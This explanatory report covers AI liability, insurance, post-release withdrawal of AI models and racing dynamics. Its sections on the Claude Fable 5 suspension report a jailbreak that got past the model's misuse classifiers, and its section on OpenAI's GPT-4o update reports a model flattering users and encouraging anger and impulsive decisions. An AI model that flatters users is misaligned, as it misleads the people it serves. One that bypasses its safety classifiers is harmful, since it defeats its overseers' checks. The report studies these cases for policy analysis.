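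Private groups can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, although California's supreme court has counted staff time that an organization spent responding to a harmful practice as such a loss. A judge would also need a great deal of technical help to write an order specifying when a frontier model is safe enough to train, whereas ordering a company to correct an advertisement is easy.

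### Punitive damages for a near miss

Ordinary lawsuits give developers little reason to prevent a disaster so large that they could never pay for it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge developers for that risk after a smaller accident, if the same kind of failure could have caused a catastrophe. Developers would pay this charge as punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss.

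A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. A model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 million, but no court could ever collect the $2 trillion. The same fault has a 2% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $5 million of damage. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, the punitive damages after the smaller accident should be:

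$20 million ÷ 0.02 = $1 billion

Before release, the developer now expects to pay 2% of $1.005 billion, or $20.1 million. This equals the total expected harm from both events.

Suppose a precaution costs $8 million and halves both risks. Under ordinary liability, it reduces the developer's expected damages by only $50,000. With punitive damages, the reduction is about $10 million, so the developer takes the precaution. Punitive damages work this way only if the developer can pay them. A company with $400 million in assets would expect to lose at most $8 million, so halving the risks would save it at most $4 million and it would skip the precaution.

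*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections to such a use of punitive damages, which would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. In the example, the punitive damages are 200 times the victim's loss, but the Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional. In 2007 the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. That rule would seem to apply even more strongly to the hypothetical victims of a catastrophe that never happened.

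It may also be hard to find smaller accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger. Suppose a different $8 million precaution halves the chance of the small accident but doesn't reduce the chance of the catastrophe. If courts still award $1 billion, the developer saves about $10 million while society gains only $50,000. A court that understood the change would remove this false incentive by doubling the award to $2 billion, but it would need very good estimates of both risks.

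Nobody has such an estimate. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 would award $10 billion, and one that put it at one in a million would award $100 million. The paper therefore doubts that developers could learn clearly enough from these awards what to fix. It prefers that the government insure the largest risks and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. In the example, the premium for the catastrophe would be $20 million, or $10 million with the first precaution. Every developer would know its premium in advance and would pay it even if it never had an accident. The government would still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but it could employ specialists and revise the premium as they learned more.

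### Whether insurers will cover AI

Compulsory insurance could make private companies do some of this pricing. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as its model. American law has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance since 1957. If the damage from an accident exceeds one plant's policy, all the operators contribute.

The paper proposes similar rules for severe AI accidents. Frontier developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, and victims could not sue anyone else. The limit would let insurers calculate the most they could lose. It would not necessarily make developers less careful, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. Making only the developer liable would reduce legal costs and prevent an insurer from facing claims against several of its clients at once. But it would also give a company that builds a risky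 app on somebody else's model less reason to be careful.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a loss of about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could cover. A loss of that size would exceed Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. No commercial insurer could cover a disaster that threatened human survival.

In the filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company adds that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have to list remote risks in such filings,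 so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But its insurance did not fully cover a much smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Some of Anthropic's promises to cover other parties' losses also have no limit.

For ordinary businesses that use AI, coverage depends on the policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers see a new market, such as Armilla, which sells policies for AI failures backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. A business whose general policy excludes AI may need to buy a separate AI policy, and the insurer can ask how well the business has tested its system.

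### Bills to widen or limit liability

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A third party is someone outside the contract between the developer and its customer, like the hospital patient. The draft aims to help people harmed by AI recover damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. It addresses a gap in the state safety laws, whose fines go to the government rather than to the people harmed.

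Several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports. Democrats plan to include company liability in the AI bills they are preparing for January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

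Other proposals would protect developers. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their models. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. This protection could make sense when a doctor is well placed to catch a model's mistake, but it would leave the patient with only the doctor to sue.

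Preemption could protect developers more broadly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June. The draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI, so most lawsuits would probably survive such a rule. But a developer could argue that a verdict about how it trained a model has the same effect as a state law on AI development. Medtronic won a similar argument over medical devices. If Congress wants to override state AI laws but still let injured people sue, saying so in the bill would be safer.

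## Withdrawing products and AI models after release

A lawsuit over a harmful product can take years, and the product may stay on sale throughout. Taking it off the market stops the harm sooner.

### The parts of a withdrawal rule

A withdrawal rule has six parts, and a weakness in any of them can leave a bad product on sale or keep a good one off the market. The 1979 grounding of the DC-10 airliner shows all six. Henry and colleagues mention it as an example of a power the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rarely uses.

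| Part | Question | The DC-10 in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What reveals a problem? | A crash in Chicago killed more than 270 people |
| Trigger | How strong must the evidence be? | Inspectors found damaged engine mounts on other DC-10s, which cast doubt on the design |
| Decision-maker | Who can act? | The FAA |
| Speed | How long does action take? | The full grounding came 12 days after the crash |
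| Appeal | Who can challenge the order, and does it apply in the meantime? | The manufacturer could appeal to a separate safety board, but the planes stayed on the ground |
| Route back | What must happen before sales or use resume? | The planes flew again after five weeks, once investigators had blamed maintenance rather than the design |

Suspending a product requires weaker evidence than withdrawing it permanently. In an earlier example, sales broke even when q, the probability that the product was good, was 0.75, but the planner waited until q fell to 0.5 because withdrawal was final. If investigators can learn as much while the product is off sale, the planner should suspend it at 0.75 and decide later whether to withdraw it. This holds only if someone investigates during the suspension.

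### Why the prospect of withdrawal changes earlier choices

In the two-period example, a power to withdraw bad products does not make the firm test anything. Suppose a regulator removes every bad product after the first period, when everyone learns the truth. A firm that releases at once earns 6 in the first period whatever happens, and another 6 if the product is good:

6 + 6q

If the firm tests first and releases only after a pass, a good product passes 90% of the time and earns 12, while a bad one passes 20% of the time and earns 6. The test costs 1, so the firm expects:

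(0.9 × 12)q + (0.2 × 6)(1 − q) − 1 = 9.6q + 0.2

Releasing at once is better for every value of q. At q = 0.5, it brings in 9, compared with 5 from testing. The power still helps society by cutting the expected loss at q = 0.5 from 20 to 5. But the planner would have tested the product and gained 5.

In Henry and colleagues' model, by contrast, a firm that faces a withdrawal rule always tests some products, however expensive the tests are. The regulator watches the evidence continuously and removes a product as soon as q falls to the threshold, even on the day after launch, whereas the firm in the two-period example can count on a full period of sales.

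If a firm releases a product whose q is only just above the threshold, a few bad reports will end its sales for good. If the same bad results arrive during testing, the firm can keep testing and hope for better ones. It may therefore delay release until q is well above the threshold, so that any withdrawal comes later. Henry and colleagues call this the postponement effect.

A small change to the two-period example produces a similar result. Suppose the regulator also removes products on the first day if q is below 0.6. The firm now earns nothing by releasing a product with q = 0.5 untested, but testing it is still worth 5 because a pass raises q to 0.82. The firm therefore tests every product with q between 0.25 and 0.6. It doesn't test products with q below 0.25, because even a pass would leave q below 0.6. It still releases products with q above 0.6 without a test, although society would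 benefit from testing those with q up to 0.88.

Henry and colleagues also compare a withdrawal rule with a liability charge that would lead the firm to withdraw at the same point. The firm tests more under the withdrawal rule, because it keeps whatever it earned from a bad product before withdrawing it. It may release the product earlier or later than under liability. It releases later if a bad product would probably be withdrawn soon after launch, because the firm then has the most to gain from waiting.

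These results assume that withdrawal is permanent. A firm that expects to be back on sale within weeks has less reason to wait.

### Vioxx and the ambiguous signal

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Its maker, Merck, ran a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older drug. The results came out in 2000 and confirmed this, but 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

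The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favored the second explanation. The published article also left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* later wrote that at least two of the authors had known about them months before publication. Merck defended the omission by saying that the heart attacks had happened after the cutoff date for the analysis.

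A large placebo-controlled trial could have settled the question, but the FDA had no power to order one for a drug it had already approved. It also could not order a new warning, and the label did not describe the heart attacks until April 2002, after long negotiations with Merck. The health secretary could suspend a drug that posed an imminent hazard, but the government had used that power only once, in 1977, and a result with two plausible explanations was weak grounds for using it again.

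Merck ran a trial to find out whether its drug Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, comparing it with a placebo in 2,586 people. By September 2004, people on Vioxx were having heart attacks, strokes and similar problems at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide about a week after it heard from the trial's safety monitors.

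At those rates, a million people who took Vioxx for a year would suffer about 7,200 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar problems, or 600 for every month of delay. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx. Henry and colleagues cite the drug as a case in which the maker's warnings to doctors did not reflect everything it knew. Also in 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval. The lack of that power had been the most important gap in the FDA's authority between 2000 and 2004.

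### Makena and the slow appeal

Makena, an injection against premature birth, stayed on sale for another four years even though the evidence was clear and the FDA had the power to act. The FDA had given it accelerated approval in 2011 based on a trial with 463 women. American doctors already recommended the treatment, so few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo in the larger confirmatory trial, and more than half of its roughly 1,700 participants came from Russia and Ukraine.

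The larger trial took about nine years and found no benefit. About 11.0% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on the placebo, and the babies were no healthier.

| Date | Event | Months since the result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | The company announces the trial's result | 0 |
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9–7 for withdrawal | 7 |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug center proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing | 19 |
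| October 2022 | The FDA holds the hearing, and advisers vote 14–1 for withdrawal | 43 |
| April 2023 | The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdraw approval | 49 |

The company had a serious argument that Makena might still help a group the second trial barely covered, because women in the first trial, all of them American, had a higher risk of premature birth than most women in the second. No other drug was approved for this use. But the company could sell Makena while it made this argument, so it had little reason to hurry. Meanwhile, women received weekly injections that carried some risk and had no proven benefit.

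In December 2022, Congress removed the requirement that the FDA hold a full hearing before withdrawing an accelerated approval. The FDA must give the company notice and reasons, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a chance to appeal in writing, and it must invite public comments. Companies now have to report on their confirmatory trials every six months. The FDA can also require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. This power would not have solved the problem with Makena, whose second trial began more than a year before approval.

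The FDA first used the new procedure for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. The final decision came about seven months after the July 2023 proposal, compared with 30 months for Makena. Pepaxto was an easy case, however, because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few partners because of its hacking abilities. Fable had additional safeguards to keep those abilities from the public. Before the launch, government agencies, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a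 wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials on a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

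The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national, in any country, use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

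The government gave two main reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Sacks considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Another official complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing that a bypass was possible, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

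Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release one, because nobody knows how to build safeguards that can't be bypassed. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and open legal process.

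The two sides also disagree about what happened beforehand. An official told Axios the government had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the government set the 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

### The disputed evidence and the new safeguard

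Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon over the next two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight of the other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

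Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed that the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions people ask when defending their own software. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, but it is specific enough for others to check. The government has published no evaluation of its own. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about how dangerous this bypass was, but that does not settle whether someone could have found a worse one. According to anonymous reports, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats these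 reports as unconfirmed, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter in their talks about the bypass.

The disagreement depends partly on how Fable's safeguards work. Its misuse classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous or ambiguous, and they also block many that are probably harmless as a safety margin. Anthropic says Amazon's method got through this margin but didn't reach anything dangerous. An official who had heard that the safeguards kept a cyberweapon from the public could see any way through them as a failure.

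Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

### How the suspension ended

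On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted American organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

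Anthropic also committed to letting the government test models that significantly extend abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can learn about it.

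### Judging the suspension

The government acted about a day after Jassy's call, far faster than anyone acted on Vioxx or Makena. That speed is defensible because officials had heard about a possible danger from a credible source, and a short suspension would have given them time to check. But Anthropic had claimed on the first evening that other models could do the same things, and although testers could probably have checked this within days, the models stayed off for nearly three weeks.

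The government learned of the signal partly by luck, on a call about something else. Anthropic has since invited researchers to report bypasses through a public program and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

The trigger was the weakest part, because nobody outside the government knew what it was. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The rule may therefore have been that a model as capable as Mythos must not have any known bypass. A company could plan for such a rule if it knew about it before launch.

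It is also unclear how the government reached its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he referred to CAISI.

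Anthropic had no formal appeal to an independent body, so it negotiated. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, and it had a serious argument. The Commerce Department had never before applied export controls to an AI model itself, and it had said in three published opinions that using software over the internet is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one argument for the government, that a rival could ask a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a copy, but finds the legal basis uncertain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds that basis at least plausible. Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on the question.

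The conditions for lifting the controls were unclear at first. Sacks promised that they would end once Anthropic fixed the bypass, but officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could get around. The final terms covered future models as well as the fault that had led to the suspension.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes public criteria, a written finding of broad and continuing harm, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence. The expiry rule would not have shortened this suspension, which lasted less than 30 days. A written finding might have shortened it, because Anthropic could have used its test results to challenge the finding in the first week.

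The episode has probably changed how companies release models. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the voluntary tests set up by the June executive order. As in Henry and colleagues' model, the threat of withdrawal gives a company a reason to produce evidence before launch. But when the grounds for withdrawal are secret, the company cannot tell what evidence would prevent one, and may try to stay on good terms with officials instead.

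### When a developer withdraws its own model

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update, which reached users by April 25, made the model flatter people. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

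OpenAI later explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It has since promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch.

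This withdrawal was easy because the fault was obvious to anyone who used the model, the company had a working older version, and customers lost almost nothing when that version was restored. Anthropic faced a harder choice with Fable because it doubted that there was a serious fault and would have had to give up its newest product while preparing to sell shares to the public. A firm's willingness to reverse a mistake when it loses little by doing so is weak evidence that it would accept a large loss to reverse one.

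### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. Since this power became enforceable in August 2026, the EU has had written rules for most of what the American suspension lacked.

The Commission can learn of possible risks from developers' reports of serious incidents or from a panel of independent scientists, who can send it a formal alert. It can then evaluate the model and demand measures to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It may first hold talks with the developer and make any promises binding, which gives the developer a way to keep the model on the market. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision, although the Commission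 can act sooner in an emergency. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The law lets the Commission decide when a recall is "necessary and appropriate", so a developer still can't predict exactly what would lead to one. The ordinary procedure would also have been far too slow for anyone who believed that Fable was an immediate danger. And the Commission's power covers only the European market, so a developer could block European users and keep selling the model elsewhere.

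### Easier than a drug recall, and harder

When a drug company recalls a drug, pharmacies have to send back their stock and patients may still have pills at home. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop all use of it within hours, as Anthropic did. It can also act more precisely than a drug company, by turning off one function or keeping the model available only to certain customers. A new classifier changes what the model does for every user at once, whereas doctors may not change what they prescribe when a drug gets a new label.

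Because of the same central control, every user loses the product at once. Companies build models into their own software, and some of that software switches to the newest model automatically. Legion complained that the suspension disrupted its product and operations every day, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. A company can redirect its requests to an older model, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises it to check first whether its contracts, data rules and internal testing requirements allow this. A hospital that had tested its software with Fable would have to test it again with the replacement.

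Individuals can depend on a model too. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, so many users objected that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. As more people rely on a model, withdrawing it becomes more disruptive and a regulator needs stronger evidence to justify it. Withdrawal is therefore easier early on. Countries can also depend on models controlled from abroad. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power over Fable a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI.

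Withdrawal also can't undo what people have already done with a model. If a criminal has used it to find a flaw in a bank's software, the criminal still knows about the flaw after the model goes offline, and the bank may have lost the tool it was using to look for flaws. Suspending a model like Mythos therefore protects people only if it hinders attackers more than defenders, which depends on what other models each group can use.

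No one can centrally shut off an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The developer can't add a new classifier to their copies either, so the repair that brought Fable back would be unavailable. If a government forbade companies to sell services based on the model, the ban would mostly affect businesses that obey the law, including those that use the model for defense.

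## How competition changes the timing of release

A firm that tests a product before selling it gives its rivals time to sell theirs first. Even a firm that pays for the harm it causes may therefore skip a test it would run if it had no rivals.

### A rival in the two-period example

In the two-period example, a liability charge of 24 leads the firm to test whenever q, the probability that the product is good, is between 0.32 and 0.86. Now suppose that testing gives a rival a 30% chance of taking the whole market before the firm can launch, while a firm that releases at once keeps the market. Testing used to be worth 14.4q − 4.6 to the firm, including the test's fee of 1. The firm still pays the fee, but it collects the rest only 70% of the time:

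0.7 × (14.4q − 3.6) − 1 = 10.08q − 3.52

Releasing at once is still worth 30q − 18, so the firm skips the test when q is above 0.73 instead of 0.86. It also abandons products with q below 0.35, a slightly higher cutoff than before.

At q = 0.8, the rival cuts the value of testing to the firm from 6.9 to 4.5, which is less than the 6 it gets from releasing at once. Even a 12% chance of losing the market would make the firm skip the test. Society would still prefer the test, because testing is worth 12.2 to society and immediate release is worth 10. If the rival's product is just as good, society loses little when the rival wins, because the profit goes to a different company. But the firm counts that profit as a loss and takes more risk to avoid it.

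A higher charge only partly solves the problem. With a charge of 36, the firm tests products with q up to 0.82 despite the rival, but it abandons all products with q below 0.44.

### Why developers might race

In the example, the rival's chance of winning is fixed. Economists and philosophers have also modeled races in which each competitor responds to the others.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds losing to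 a rival. Enmity is the same for every team but varies from case to case, from zero, where a team doesn't care who wins, to full enmity, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the maximum skill is 2, so differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as giving up all safety.

| What teams know about skill | 2 teams, full enmity | 5 teams, full enmity | 2 teams, half enmity | 5 teams, half enmity |
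|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own level | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's level | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Probability of disaster*

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger here. But adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

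More surprisingly, information about rivals can increase the danger. A leading team that can see a close rival has a reason to take risks. At full enmity, its safety level equals its lead, so a team that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill can't tell when cutting corners would help. But the model assumes that every team already knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are. It therefore leaves out the main reason for making developers publish their test results, so this finding gives little reason to oppose laws that require it.

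The model also includes only one race. A real developer that loses its lead in September can release a better AI model in December, which makes losing matter less.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a quantitative model of a race between three laboratories, from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. The laboratory that finishes first has the best chance of a commercial prize, but going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

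If the laboratories race, the period takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximizes their combined value, it takes 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. To explain the gap, Gan works out how much danger another month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. For a racing laboratory, the answer is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). The result is about 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. The rest arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

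Restraint by one laboratory helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace, the other two slow only partly, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on research. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't show that competition is really this strong. If the probability of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 4%, and the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. The common rule is also extreme, because it cuts capability research to less than 0.1% of computing power. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year,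 the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but they did not promise to limit their speed. In the model, such promises can make each month of research safer, but laboratories respond by going faster. When every laboratory uses 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe in a race falls only to 54%.

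### When competition produces more safety research

Competition doesn't always reduce the total effort spent looking for harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether the product is harmful. More investigation makes the firm less likely to finish the product. When two firms compete, investigating more also makes a firm less likely to win the market.

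In their numerical example, a firm without competitors spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation, which gives it a 47.5% chance of learning how harmful the product is. Two competing firms each spend less, but if either discovers the harm, everyone learns of it, so the total chance of discovery can be higher.

| Role of luck in who wins (σ) | Each competitor's chance of discovery | Chance that at least one discovers the harm | Chance with a single firm |
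|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 1.0 | 18.1% | 32.9% | 47.5% |
| 1.5 | 26.9% | 46.6% | 47.5% |
| 1.75 | 29.2% | 49.9% | 47.5% |
| 2.0 | 30.8% | 52.1% | 47.5% |

Whether competition increases or reduces investigation depends on how much luck determines the winner. If the firm that puts slightly more into development nearly always wins, neither firm can risk investigating. If the winner depends largely on chance, being careful does little to reduce a firm's chance of winning. Total investigation can even exceed the level that is best for society, since it delays good products too.

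The higher total also depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. First, one firm's discovery must apply to the other's product and become public, even if the firm that made the discovery never finishes its own. Second, firms must have a reason to investigate. In the example, a firm earns two and a half times as much from a product whose harm is known as from one whose harm is unknown, as it might if a regulator would otherwise ban the product. Without such a reward, neither a single firm nor two competitors would investigate.

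In all these models, the danger depends on how much a firm gains by saving a little time. Armstrong and colleagues find less risk when skill matters more, and Figueroa and colleagues find that firms investigate more when luck matters more. Skill and luck have the same effect because a firm can't improve either by cutting corners. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of finishing early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

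Nobody has measured the advantage of releasing first for AI developers. Many customers can switch to a better model within days, so a lead of a few weeks may be worth little. But a small lead may grow if a company uses its best model to build the next one.

### Giving defenders a head start

Staged release can ease the pressure because the firm can sign up important customers while it continues to test. Suppose early access for a few partners lowers the rival's chance of taking the market to 10%, from 30%. The firm in the example now tests products with q up to 0.81 instead of 0.73, leaving aside what it earns from the partners and any harm they suffer.

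For a model that is good at hacking, it also matters who gets access first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between a defender and an attacker who both use AI to look for the same software flaws. The attacker must find a flaw and write code to exploit it, while the defender must find it, write, test and distribute a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Distributing the patch also shows the attacker where the flaw was.

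Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the model in use. For example, an attacker who has found a flaw has a 14% chance each week of turning it into a working attack with Claude Opus 4.6, and a 26% chance with Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos. Adding up the average waiting times for a single flaw gives a simplified picture of the contest.

| Who has which model | Attack ready after | Repair sent out after |
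|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides a better AI model widens the attacker's lead, because the attacker has fewer steps and Mythos speeds those up most. If only the defender has it, the defender usually finishes the repair first. In the full model, the developer's best choice is to give defenders Mythos 24 weeks before everyone else. This reduces the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 when everyone gets it at once. Withholding Mythos from both sides does worse than the head start.

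Landolt and colleagues tested the result by varying the success rates. For four successive steps from one model to a stronger one, a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. The length of the head start is much less certain, because it is 24 weeks with two flaws to repair but 12 with only one, and real software has far more than two.

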